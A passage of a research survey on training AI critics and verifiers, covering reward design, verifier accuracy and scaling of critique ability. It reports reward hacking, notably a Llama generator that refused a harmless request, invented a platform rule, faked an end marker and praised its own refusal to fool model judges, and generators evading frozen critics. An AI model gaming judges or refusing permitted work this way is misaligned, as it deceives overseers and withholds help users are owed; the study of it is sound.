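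The training compares several attempts at the same question, each with its own first answer, and calculates credit as in GRPO. The example below has four attempts, one for each possible change.

| First answer, then revision | Final-answer reward | Credit | *ReCrit* reward | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1 | +1.00 | 1.0 | +1.15 |
| Right, then right | 1 | +1.00 | 0.6 | +0.63 |
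| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | −1.00 | −0.1 | −0.30 |
| Right, then wrong | 0 | −1.00 | −1.0 | −1.48 |

A reward based only on the final answer gives the same score whether the model corrected its answer after feedback or was right all along. The four-way reward scores these two cases differently. This works only because the first answers in the group differ. If they were all right or all wrong, only two rewards would be possible, and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel the chosen weights.

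Rewarding a correction more than a correct first answer could train a model to give wrong first answers and then fix them. *ReCrit* reduces this risk by giving credit mainly for the second response. First-answer accuracy fell by at most three points on any test with a 4-billion-parameter model, and didn't fall on any test with a 9-billion-parameter one.

The table shows how Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, changed as the researchers added each part of the method. The figures are averages over tests in chemistry, biology and earth science. Corrected and abandoned answers are given as percentages of all questions.

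| Version | First answer right | Corrected | Abandoned | Right after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.29% | 2.78% | 2.68% | 45.40% |
| Final-answer reward | 44.86% | 3.89% | 3.72% | 45.03% |
| Reward based on the four changes | 45.91% | 7.54% | 3.33% | 50.12% |
| With adjusted weights | 46.14% | 7.27% | 2.17% | 51.24% |
| With more credit for the second response | 46.57% | 8.11% | 1.68% | 53.00% |
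| With a separate model to choose the final answer | 46.63% | 13.54% | 4.58% | 55.59% |

The final-answer reward increased both corrections and abandoned answers by almost the same amount, so it produced no net gain. The four-way reward doubled the share of corrections while slightly reducing the share of abandoned answers.

The last row adds another model of the same size, which reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and chooses one. The paper presents this model mainly as a way to tidy the final answer's format, but adding it raised the share of abandoned answers from 1.68% to 4.58%, so it clearly also changed which answer was chosen. The 53.0% result without this model is therefore a better measure of what the reward achieved.

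Even with this extra model, the complete system can give up many right answers. On the biology test, the 4-billion-parameter version gave up 12 of its 42 right first answers, compared with 2 of 43 before training. A user with a right answer would therefore have been more likely to lose it by asking for a check after training than before. The system still improved overall because it also corrected 31 wrong answers.

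### Paying the critic only when the revision improves

*ProCrit* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) returns to a separate critic for a less clear-cut task, detecting sarcasm in social-media posts that combine text and an image. The generator analyzes whether a post is sarcastic, then the critic writes feedback and rates the reasoning 0, 1 or 2. The generator then writes a new analysis. Both models start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that can read images.

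The critic's reward has three parts. The critic gets 1 for using the required format. For its rating s of the generator's first answer, it gets s − 1 if the answer is right and 1 − s if it is wrong. For its feedback, it gets 1 if a fixed copy of the generator changes a wrong answer to a right one, −1 if the copy changes a right answer to a wrong one, and 0 otherwise.

Because the answer is either "yes" or "no", the reward for feedback is identical to the change reward that made the mathematics critic too cautious. Xu and colleagues combine it with a reward for judging, much as Critique-RL does, but in one stage. The reward for judging also discourages the middle rating of 1, which always gets a reward of 0. The critic does better by giving a 2 when the answer is probably right and a 0 when it is probably wrong. This conflicts with the critic's instructions, which allow for a right answer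 that rests on poor reasoning.

After training the critic, the researchers trained the generator to write initial analyses and revise them using the critic's feedback. They then tested different kinds of revision with this generator on MMSD2.0, a set of Twitter posts. The scores are F1 for labelling posts as sarcastic.

| Revision | F1 on MMSD2.0 |
|---|---|
| None | 81.1 |
| By the generator without feedback | 75.9 |
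| With the supervised critic | 81.5 |
| With the critic after reinforcement learning | 83.1 |

A second try without feedback made the results much worse, so extra attempts can't explain the critic's benefit. But the comparison favours the final critic, because the generator was trained with that critic's feedback and not with feedback from the alternatives. Four more rounds of critique and revision added only 0.2 points.

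Removing the reward for useful feedback lowered F1 on MMSD2.0 by 0.5 points, removing the reward for accurate ratings lowered it by 0.9, and removing the reward for correct formatting lowered it by 0.7. Because removing the formatting reward had a similar effect, the result is hard to attribute to the two rewards for critique quality.

The critic made the results worse on redEval, a set of Reddit posts that tests whether the method works outside its training data. F1 fell from 84.8 to 83.7, and accuracy from 87.2% to 85.7%. The published rates imply that revision correctly identified about nine more of the 395 sarcastic posts but mislabelled about 24 more of the 609 sincere ones as sarcastic. Xu and colleagues attribute the lower F1 partly to the larger share of sincere posts in this set. That can't be the whole explanation, because the first analyses scored higher on the same posts.

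## Training experiments that reward a correct verdict

Critique-RL's first stage rewarded the critic only for its verdicts. Several other projects train a verifier with this reward alone, because developers can use reliable verdicts by themselves to pick the best of several answers or to reward a generator during training. Training a generator is the harder test of a verifier, because the generator can learn to exploit errors the verifier misses.

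An outside check on the verdicts limits this problem, but the quality of the check varies a lot between tasks. Unit tests can determine whether most short programs work. Mathematicians can check proofs, but slowly. For open-ended writing, researchers often have nothing better than another model's verdict.

### Verdicts checked by running code

In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained verifiers to choose the one correct program from a list of two to five without running any of them. The researchers had already run every program, so they could give a reward of 1 for choosing the one that passed all its tests and 0 for choosing another. An answer in the wrong format got −1. Choosing at random would succeed 32.1% of the time.

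The verifiers had 1.5, 7 or 14 billion parameters. The researchers trained them on 50,000 lists of programs from fairly small generators, in which the wrong programs failed at least half of their tests. They then tested the verifiers on similar lists, on programs from larger generators, on wrong programs that passed 70% to 90% of their tests, and on programs edited to make wrong ones look better and right ones look worse.

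The study's main purpose was to find out which expensive parts of reinforcement learning a verifier needs. The full method used GRPO and let the verifier reason for up to 16,384 tokens before choosing. The researchers compared it with three cheaper methods:

- **Without long reasoning:** the verifier wrote a short explanation before its choice, with a limit of 4,096 tokens.
- **Without negative examples:** the verifier learned to imitate its correct judgements, but training did nothing to make its wrong ones less likely.
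- **Without fresh data:** the verifier learned from a fixed set of better and worse judgements, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better output in each pair relative to the worse one. The full method used judgements that the verifier had just written.

The table shows average accuracy over the four tests.

| Training method | 1.5B verifier | 14B verifier | Cost per training step, 14B |
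|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 44.4% | 80.5% | $36.99 |
| Without long reasoning | 35.4% | 54.3% | $9.46 |
| Without negative examples | 32.3% | about 68% | $12.91 |
| Without fresh data | 21.1% | 73.9% | $7.09 |

Long reasoning helped larger verifiers more, adding 9 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 15 at 7 billion and 26 at 14 billion. Most of the benefit came from the higher token limit. When both versions were limited to 4,096 tokens, the reasoning version led by only one or two points at the two smaller sizes and by eight at the largest. Even this lead may not be due to reasoning alone, because the two versions started from different models.

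Negative examples added about 12.6 points at every size. They also kept training stable; without them, the larger verifiers' rewards stopped rising and even fell.

Fresh data seemed to help the smallest verifier most, adding 23 points, compared with 7 for the largest. But the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier trained on fixed data produced a readable choice only 43% of the time, and the researchers counted every unreadable answer as wrong. Its overall score of 21.1% suggests that it was right in about 49% of the cases where it did choose (21.1 divided by 43), which is higher than the full method's 44.4%. Those cases may have been easier than average, but much of what fresh data taught the small verifier may still have been how to finish an answer in the right format.

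The results also offer some evidence on whether a verifier stays useful as generators improve. The best 14-billion-parameter verifier chose correctly 88.0% of the time on lists like those it was trained on and 83.7% of the time on programs by generators with up to 70 billion parameters. Its accuracy fell to 66.8% on the near misses, even though small generators had written them. Subtle errors therefore lowered its accuracy much more than stronger generators did. However, a stronger generator's remaining errors may well be subtler, and the incorrect programs in the test with larger generators all failed at least half of their tests.

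On the near misses, neither fresh data nor negative examples helped the largest verifier much. Its accuracy was 67.6% without fresh data and 65.2% without negative examples, but only 44.2% without long reasoning. A developer who mainly wants to catch subtle bugs could therefore use fixed data and save about four fifths of the training cost.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues also had a 7-billion-parameter generator write 16 solutions to each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems and used the verifiers to choose among them. A random choice was right 15.6% of the time, and a choice based on running the code was right 26.2%. The best verifier reached 24.8%, or about 87% of the gain from running the code. The researchers didn't try the harder test of training a generator with any of the verifiers, because such experiments are expensive and hard to interpret.

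### Proofs and invented faults

None of these rewards depends on the verifier's reasons. A verifier that rejects a program because of a bug that doesn't exist gets the full reward if the program contains a different bug. This matters more for mathematical proofs, where there may be no final answer to check against an answer key and the reader needs to know which step fails.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, addressed this problem at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. They collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, had a model write solutions, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error got 0. The verifier had to list the faults in each proof and then predict its score. Its reward was

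1 − |s′ − s|

where s is the mathematician's score and s′ is the prediction. An answer in the wrong format earned nothing. This reward makes 0.5 a safe guess, since it can't be wrong by more than half a point. If the three scores were equally common, a verifier that gave every proof 0.5 would have an average reward of 0.67.

The reward also has a loophole, because a verifier that predicts 0 for a proof with a fatal error gets the full reward even if the fault it describes isn't there. To close the loophole, the mathematicians scored a set of the verifier's reports on whether the faults were real and justified the predicted score. The researchers then trained a "meta-verifier" to predict the mathematicians' scores, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so that a correct prediction with an invented fault could earn nothing.

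The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the predicted proof scores did not become more accurate. Measuring only verdict accuracy would therefore not have shown the improvement. However, the quality scores came from the meta-verifier, which had also supplied the reward, so some of the rise could reflect faults that the meta-verifier accepts but a mathematician wouldn't.

The verifier then provided the reward for a generator. In each round of training, the generator started as a copy of the trained verifier, but it was still a poor judge of its own work. When the researchers asked it to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even if the separate verifier could easily find faults. They therefore changed the generator's reward to

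0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assigned score × quality of the self-assessment

A fatally flawed proof presented as perfect earns no reward. The same proof with an accurate account of its faults can earn 0.24, and a perfect proof with a correct assessment earns 1. The generator therefore gains by reporting faults it can't fix, but gains much more by fixing those it can.

### Keeping the verifier ahead

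As the generator improves, its proofs contain subtler faults, which the verifier may miss in a single reading. The verifier needs new training examples of these faults, but marking them takes experts longer and longer. Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with repeated checking:

1. The verifier writes many separate reports on the same proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each report of a fault several times, and the report counts only if most of the checks confirm it.
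3. If enough confirmed reports agree on the lowest score, that score becomes the proof's label. If no reported fault survives, the label is 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to an expert.

Suppose one report has a 20% chance of catching a particular fault. If the reports miss it independently, there is a 97% chance that at least one of 16 will catch it. The label is then better than the verifier's usual verdict, so training on it can teach the verifier to find in one reading what previously took many. The method also assumes that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding it, which is also why critics are supposed to help people.

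Running the verifier repeatedly doesn't help with a fault that it never detects. All 16 reports would miss the fault, the proof would get a label of 1, and the verifier would be trained to approve similar proofs. How serious this risk is depends on how often all 16 reports miss the same fault. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgements, but they don't give a rate of agreement. They used no human labels in the last two rounds of training.

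The final results suggest that the generator mostly learned to write better proofs, not to fool the verifier. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked these proofs, so the generator couldn't have succeeded by exploiting the verifier's weaknesses. These results took a lot of computation: 64 initial proofs per problem, 64 reports on each proof and up to 16 rounds of revision. The proofs that fully solved a problem passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model usually identified the real faults in its proofs.

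Checking the reported faults made the reports more trustworthy, but it's unclear how much it improved the proofs, because the paper doesn't compare this generator with one trained without the meta-verifier.

### Checking one likely error at a time

A biography may contain dozens of factual claims, and a program may have to handle an unlimited number of inputs. An outside source can check each claim or input, but checking all of them is impractical or impossible. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a critic to choose which ones to check.

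An output is fully correct only if it meets every requirement. If R(s, a, c) is 1 when answer a to prompt s meets requirement c and 0 when it doesn't, then the answer's correctness is the smallest value of R over all requirements. The critic's task is to find a requirement where R is 0. Training therefore has the form

maximise over generators, minimise over critics: average of R(s, a, c)

The critic names one claim that is probably false or one test that the program will probably fail, and an outside validator checks it. If the validator confirms the error, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed. The critic gains nothing by inventing a fault, because the validator would reject it.

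The preprint *RLAC* (2025) describes a test with biographies of 170 people, 120 for training and 50 for evaluation. The validator compared claims with Wikipedia. The main measure was FactScore, the share of an output's facts that are correct. The table shows results for eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Correct facts | Wrong facts | FactScore | Checks during training |
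|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| Fixed reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| Critic and generator trained together | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

The critic reduced the number of checks by a factor of 5.7. This saving is more impressive than the rise in FactScore from 0.867 to 0.889, since each biography lost an average of 0.8 wrong facts and 0.8 correct ones. On four-sentence biographies, the scores were 0.796 and 0.786, and the critic reduced checks by a factor of 4.4. The saving should grow with length, because there are more facts to check but the critic still identifies only a few claims.

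The researchers then froze the critic to see whether it needed to keep learning. With a 4-billion-parameter generator, the frozen critic produced a slightly higher FactScore than the one that kept learning (0.825 compared with 0.817). But the generator achieved this by writing less, which can raise FactScore because it measures only the share of facts that are correct. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct facts with the frozen critic, compared with 21.6 with the learning critic and 19.6 before training.

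By the end of training, the frozen critic had also stopped finding many errors. The validator confirmed about 19% of the errors that critic named, compared with about 40% for the learning critic. About 17.5% of all the facts in that generator's test biographies were wrong, so naming claims at random might have worked almost as well. The validator matters even more, because when the researchers replaced its verdicts with random ones, FactScore fell to 0.607, slightly below the untrained generator's 0.619.

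### The same method on code

For programs, the critic proposes a test case, and the validator uses a simulated solution to check the result. That solution can be wrong, so the check is less reliable than the one in *Aletheia*. The comparison method, AceCoder-Rule, runs a fixed set of tests on every program. The table gives average scores over nine measures from standard programming benchmarks.

| Starting model | No further training | Fixed set of tests | Critic and generator trained together |
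|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B base | 50.8 | 52.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B instruct | 55.1 | 55.9 | 56.6 |

The gains over the fixed tests are less than a point, but *RLAC* needed 192,000 test runs, compared with 7.86 million. Most of this 97.5% reduction comes from training on fewer problems, about 2,000 instead of 22,000. Per problem, the critic cut the number of test runs from about 360 to 96, a factor of 3.7. The good results from so few problems may still be due to the critic, but the experiment doesn't include training with fixed tests on the same 2,000 problems.

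A frozen critic was again easier to evade than one that kept learning. The share of its tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the learning critic's share stayed above 39%. The researchers found that the frozen critic had begun proposing small variations of earlier tests, and that the generator avoided them by simplifying its programs instead of fixing the bugs. The effect on the final result was small. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, accuracy was 92.1% with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the learning one, a difference of two problems.

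### Predicting the result of an expensive experiment

Some verdicts can be checked reliably, but the check takes too much computation to run often. To find out whether a change to a machine-learning program improves it, researchers usually have to train and evaluate a new model. In *Verify Less, Evolve More*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained critics to predict the result from a short description of the current program and the proposed change.

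The researchers collected about 28,000 changes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, had proposed and implemented, and ran each one. The critic first learned to imitate Gemini's critiques that reached the right verdict. Reinforcement learning then gave it a reward of 1 for correctly predicting "improve", "tie" or "lose" and −1 for a wrong prediction.

Gemini couldn't reach the right verdict on about 24% of the examples used for imitation and evaluation, even after a hint ruled out its most common wrong answer. The researchers then told Gemini the result for these examples and asked it to write reasoning that led to that result. This reasoning may sound convincing without explaining why the change worked or failed, and the project has no equivalent of DeepSeek's meta-verifier to check it.

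The form of the reasoning still affected the verdicts. The critics had to compare the two programs under a fixed list of criteria for each task before deciding. With this requirement, reinforcement learning raised the smaller critic's accuracy from 55.6% to 60.7%. When the critic could reason freely, training lowered its accuracy from 54.6% to 40.3% and made its analyses shorter and more superficial, which suggests that rewarding correct verdicts can damage the reasoning behind them.

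On 1,500 test examples, critics with 9 and 35 billion parameters predicted the result correctly 60.7% and 63.3% of the time, compared with 46.6% for Gemini. Their lead over DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a general-purpose judge with no training on the task, was smaller, as it scored 58.1%. Its accuracy and F1 score imply that it approved almost every change, so about 58% of the test changes must have been improvements. A critic that always output "improve" would also have scored about 58%.

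We can also use the published scores to estimate how each critic did on good and bad changes separately. For the table, we assume that 58.4% of the changes were improvements and count a tie as a failure to improve.

| Critic | Improvements approved | Other changes rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 49% | 54% |
| Trained critic, 9B | 88% | 36% | 62% |
| Trained critic, 35B | 83% | 49% | 66% |

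By this estimate, Gemini did little better than guessing. The larger trained critic was clearly better, but only because it accepted more of the good changes. It accepted about as many of the bad ones as Gemini did.

Even a weak prediction can save money if it helps researchers choose what to test. In the next experiment, Gemini proposed 16 changes at a time, and the researchers tested only the one that received the most favourable votes from a critic. With the same number of tests, the average score over 11 areas of machine learning was 38.8 without a critic, 39.9 with Gemini as the critic and 41.5 with the trained 9-billion-parameter critic. About half of the trained critic's gain came from language-model tasks, where the score rose from 18.0 to 32.6. The untrained version reached 32.5 on those tasks, so training can't explain that part of the gain.

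Bai and colleagues also used the critics to provide rewards for training a model to propose better changes. The critic judged each proposal 16 times. If at least 13 of the verdicts agreed, that verdict determined the reward. Otherwise the researchers tested the proposal by running the experiment. Only 36.3% of the proposals needed a test, so a budget of 10,000 tests lasted about 110 training steps instead of 40.

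The resulting models scored 25.2 and 24.6 on real tasks, compared with 19.6 and 19.3 for models trained with a real test of every proposal. These scores come from running the proposed changes, so the models had learned to make better proposals, not just to get favorable verdicts from the critic. But disagreement between verdicts doesn't reveal every mistake the critic makes. In a separate analysis, a similar rule caught about 70% of the critic's errors, and the other 30% would have become false rewards in training. When the researchers removed the real tests, performance generally kept improving over 160 steps, but they checked this on only two tasks.

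Another experiment updated the critic with results from the task it was working on. Reinforcement learning improved the final score in only four of eight comparisons. One possible reason is that good changes become rarer as the program improves, so a critic can raise its reward by predicting failure more often, which doesn't help in choosing what to test. The final score improved in all eight comparisons with a different method, which showed the measured scores to a copy of the critic and trained the critic to match the copy's reasoning.

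### When the only check is another model

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied open-ended requests, which had no outside check. They used scores from 0 to 9 by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as a stand-in for the truth, and trained smaller verifiers, which they call judges, to predict those scores. They then trained generators with the judges' scores as rewards and had gpt-oss-120b score the generators' answers.

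Some judges gave a score immediately. Others reasoned first, and most of these had learned by imitating gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning before a stage of reinforcement learning. That stage paid a judge

1 − (predicted score − true score)² ÷ 81

for a valid score and −1 for an invalid one. The table shows how closely several judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b, where 100 is perfect agreement, and how highly gpt-oss-120b rated the generators trained with them.

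| Judge | Agreement | Final rating of the generators |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with marking criteria for each request | 89.7 | low |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | low |
| 8B, reasoning first copied from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | high |
| 4B, reasoning first copied from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | high |

Most generators trained with judges that didn't reason eventually received the top score of 9 from their own judge, while their ratings from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent it either.

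Agreement on a fixed set of answers didn't predict which judges would fail. The 14-billion-parameter judge with marking criteria had the highest agreement in the table, but its generators exploited it. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had the lowest, yet its generators got high ratings. A generator in training can find unusual answers that the judge misjudges, while a fixed test contains ordinary answers.

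The high ratings came from a more elaborate version of the same failure. After about 1,100 steps of training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model refused a request to write about personal habits. It claimed that platform rules banned the request, wrote a fake end-of-response marker, and added an assessment praising the refusal. It then made up a rule against exactly what the user had asked for. The researchers read about 100 of the model's outputs and found the same strategy throughout. They revised gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to warn against it, but this did not work.

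The small judge had probably learned gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses along with its standards, which would explain why a generator trained against the small judge could also fool the large one. But the same strategy also fooled GPT-4.1, a judge from outside the experiment that compares answers on the Arena-Hard benchmark. On the benchmark's creative-writing part, the Llama generator scored 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5 and 92.4% for OpenAI's o3. When the researchers trained the generator with a judge that compared pairs of answers, it scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult requests.

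A second judge is therefore a weak safeguard, at least when the same company made both judges, as with GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b. The researchers found the problem by reading the outputs. The Qwen generators in the same study didn't reach comparable scores on Arena-Hard, so the result also depends on the starting model.

### How much more capable the verifier has to be

Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues, in *RLLM*, got better results when the judge was much more capable than the generator. They used a 32-billion-parameter judge to train a 1.7-billion-parameter generator, and concluded that a large capability gap is essential. They call this the generator-verifier gap, but it compares two models' capabilities and is different from the generation-verification gap that Song and colleagues defined.

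The researchers trained the judge on 18,774 of the small generator's answers to mathematics problems, which gpt-oss-120b had labelled correct or incorrect. They then used the judge's scores as the reward for training the generator. The table shows the generator's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training problems | Usual reward | Usual method | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
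| Easy to check, reference answers available | rule-based checker | 39.6% | 40.9% |
| Hard to check, reference answers available | rule-based checker | 35.7% | 43.2% |
| Easy to check, no reference answers | scalar reward model | 37.3% | 41.2% |
| Hard to check, no reference answers | scalar reward model | 36.0% | 43.4% |

The judge helped most on problems whose answers are hard to check by rule, for example because the same expression can be written in many ways. These gains are more convincing than the study's smaller gains on open-ended requests, which depend on judgments made by models.

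The judge's training mattered as well as its size. The trained judge was a better source of rewards than gpt-oss-120b, the larger model that had supplied the labels. Judges trained on another model's answers also did worse. A verifier therefore seems to need practice on the kinds of errors its own generator makes, as in *RLAC*, where the frozen critic fell behind.

Other experiments suggest that a verifier doesn't always have to be more capable than the generator. If it did, developers would have no verifier for their most capable model. In *RLAC*, the critic and generator started from the same model, and Bai and colleagues used critics and generators of equal size. In both cases, though, an outside check could correct the critic during training. DeepSeek used the same model as verifier and generator, and used extra computation to make up for the verifier not being more capable. This works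 only for faults that the verifier can sometimes find.

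## Critique quality measured across model sizes

A critic can learn only from faults it sometimes finds, so it matters whether larger models find more of them. It also matters whether larger models' own answers are harder to criticise. Saunders and colleagues measured both in 2022, using the summarisation data from their experiment on helping reviewers. Most later studies give models of different sizes the same answers to criticise. That can show whether critiques improve with size, but not whether models can still find the mistakes in their own answers as they get larger.

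### Five models criticising their own summaries

Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned five pre-trained models on the same summarisation data and ranked them by fine-tuning loss, which measures how badly a model predicts human-written examples. Ranking them by number of parameters would have been misleading because the models also differed in other ways, including their pre-training data. Among the directly comparable models, those with more parameters had lower losses.

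Each model wrote summaries and then criticised them. Contractors found nothing to criticise in under 15% of the weakest models' summaries and over 30% of the strongest models'. When every model criticised every other model's summaries, the flaws in stronger models' summaries were also harder to point out. Even so, the stronger models' critiques of their own summaries were helpful more often. By this measure, critique ability improved faster than the summaries became harder to criticise.

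The trend held both for all summaries and for only those in which a contractor had found a flaw. The result for all summaries avoids a possible bias in the other result. Contractors may have missed more of the subtle flaws in strong models' summaries, and leaving those summaries out would make the strong models look like better critics than they were.

A critique could count as helpful even if it was trivial. In one published sample, the largest model wrote "principals" instead of "principles" in its summary of an article about Mike Pompeo's view of human rights. All five of its critiques were about the spelling, and three counted as helpful. The trend therefore shows that larger models more often found a flaw in their own summaries, but not necessarily the most serious one.

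Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental, and they didn't know whether it would hold if models were trained with reinforcement learning both to answer and to critique. The training data also contained more critiques of strong models' summaries, which could have favoured the strong models, although the researchers thought this effect was minimal. On four artificial tasks whose answers a program could check, larger models were generally also better at criticising their own flawed answers, but the trend was less consistent.

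### Whether the critiques improved the summaries

Each model also revised its summaries, either after reading its own critique or without one. The model could keep the original if it judged the revision worse. Contractors clearly preferred the larger models' final versions to the originals, but revision made little or no difference for the smaller models. When the models had to accept every revision, the small ones did exceptionally badly after reading a critique.

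Revising with a critique beat direct revision only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it scored as most helpful. That takes extra computation, which a model could also use for other methods. Writing eight new summaries and choosing the best did about as well as choosing among critiques, and choosing among eight direct revisions may have done better than either. The results were noisy, but they suggest that large models could improve their summaries without a written critique.

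Critiques still matter for oversight, because a direct revision doesn't tell a reviewer what was wrong with the old summary.

### Recognising a flaw and stating it

A reviewer who relies on critiques also needs to know whether the model detects flaws it doesn't report. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared three abilities: writing answers, telling good answers from bad ones, and explaining what is wrong with bad ones. To put all three on one scale, they measured how much each kind of judgement helped in choosing between two answers from the same model.

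1. **Generator:** take one answer without choosing.
2. **Discriminator:** take the answer to which the model gives the lower probability of containing a flaw.
3. **Critique:** have the model criticise both answers, ask a person how valid and severe each critique is, and take the answer with the less severe valid critique.

On this scale, the discriminator-critique gap is the quality of the answers chosen by the discriminator minus the quality of those chosen by critique.

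One measure of quality was the win rate, the share of comparisons in which people preferred the chosen answer to an ordinary answer by the same model. With two answers to choose from, the highest possible win rate is 75%. To see why, suppose the ordinary answer is a random pick from the same pair. Half the time it is the chosen answer, which counts as half a win, and half the time it is the worse answer, which always loses. The win rate is then ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 75%. With N answers, the maximum is 1 − 1/(2N).

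A discriminator that picks the better answer with probability p has a win rate of 25% + p/2. Guessing gives 50%, and a win rate of 60% means that it picked the better answer 70% of the time. A small difference in win rate can therefore hide a difference in judgement twice as large. Ties lower the ceiling further. If answers are simply right or wrong, the win rate is

(1 + accuracy after choosing − accuracy before choosing) ÷ 2

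Even a perfect discriminator then reaches at most 62.5%, which happens when the generator is right half the time and choosing raises its accuracy to 75%.

The table shows the sign of the gap on each task. On the four artificial tasks, a program instead of a person checked whether each critique was valid.

| Task | What a critique has to state | Discriminator-critique gap |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising one aspect of a passage | a flaw in the summary | positive |
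| 3-SAT: choosing true or false for each variable to satisfy a logical formula | a clause that the answer doesn't satisfy | positive |
| Adding two six-digit numbers | a wrong digit and its correct value | negative |
| Alphabetising a list | a missing or extra word, or two neighbouring words in the wrong order | negative |
| RACE: answering several reading-comprehension questions | a question with a wrong answer, and the right answer | negative |

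As the models got stronger, choosing summaries by verdict and choosing them by critique may both have become slightly more effective, but the gap between them stayed about the same, with verdicts still ahead. The gap may have shrunk with model size on most of the artificial tasks and grown on RACE. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the gap depends on the task and that it was unclear whether it could be closed in general.

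### Why the gap can be negative

The negative gaps probably come from the way critiques were checked. If a model can't tell which of two sums is wrong but has to criticise both, it may guess that a particular digit is wrong, and the program will confirm the guess if it is right. The critique method then rejects the wrong sum even though the model had little confidence in its criticism, whereas the discriminator has to choose without the program's check.

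Saunders and colleagues regard this as a real advantage of having a person judge the critiques. It may also help explain why CriticGPT described bugs that a separate classifier had missed, since people judged whether each critique included the planted bug. A fairer comparison would replace the person with the model's own estimate of whether the critique is valid. Saunders and colleagues expected the discriminator to do better than critiques in that comparison on the artificial tasks, but they didn't test this on those tasks.

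The discriminator may also have an advantage that critiques can't match. It might associate a contractor's writing style with flawed summaries, which could improve its choices even when it identifies no flaw that it could explain to a reader.

Showing people more critiques of each summary narrowed the gap with the discriminator but didn't close it. Eight critiques worked better than one, even when the model had picked that one as the best of eight. In another test, the largest model had to tell honest summaries from deliberately misleading ones. Its accuracy when judging a summary by the strongest of several critiques rose with the number of critiques, but levelled off below the accuracy of its direct verdicts.

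### Silent error correction in newer models

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can also notice errors without reporting them. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted mistakes into the models' reasoning and found that they sometimes still reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake or its correction. The models' internal activity differed when their reasoning contained an inserted mistake, and the paper used that difference to control how well they detected errors.

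This supports the idea that a model can detect a flaw without mentioning it in its text. But these models were solving problems, not reviewing them, which may be why they didn't mention the mistake. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) tested 15 models on questions with flawed premises. The models pointed out the flaw far more often when instructed to check for errors. Without that instruction, OpenAI's o4-mini did so only 4% of the time.

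When asked for a critique, newer models may therefore point out some flaws they would otherwise not mention. The lack of a request can't explain the 2022 gap on summaries, because the model had to critique every answer.

### Benchmarks that count a verdict as a critique

Several later benchmarks test models on a fixed set of answers, but they don't all measure the same ability. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) defines critique as identifying flaws in an answer, but scores only the final verdict. In one example, a customer buys two packs of razors under a buy-one-get-one-free offer, and the proposed solution charges her for both. The critic points out that the second pack is free and judges the answer incorrect. It would have received the same score if it had reached that verdict through faulty reasoning.

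Luo and colleagues collected 780,000 answers from five sizes of Google's PaLM-2 model and kept about 3,000. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), HumanEval (code) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). They chose convincing wrong answers, such as the most frequent wrong answer to a mathematics problem or a program that passed most of its tests.

On mathematics and TruthfulQA, models of medium size or smaller did about as well as guessing, and only the largest PaLM-2 model did clearly better. On code, even that model was right only 54.14% of the time. Luo and colleagues see this as evidence that critique ability emerges only in large models. Their choice of difficult examples may have made the change look more abrupt. They mostly kept questions on which the models gave a mix of right and wrong answers, and they found that critique accuracy was lower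 on these questions. Small models might have done better than chance on easier ones.

When the PaLM-2 models judged their own answers, their accuracy rose with size on mathematics but stayed near chance on TruthfulQA. Luo and colleagues suggest that a model can catch a calculation error by rechecking its work, but a false belief that led to a wrong answer will also make that answer look right. If so, a larger model may not be better at catching its own mistakes unless its beliefs are also more accurate.

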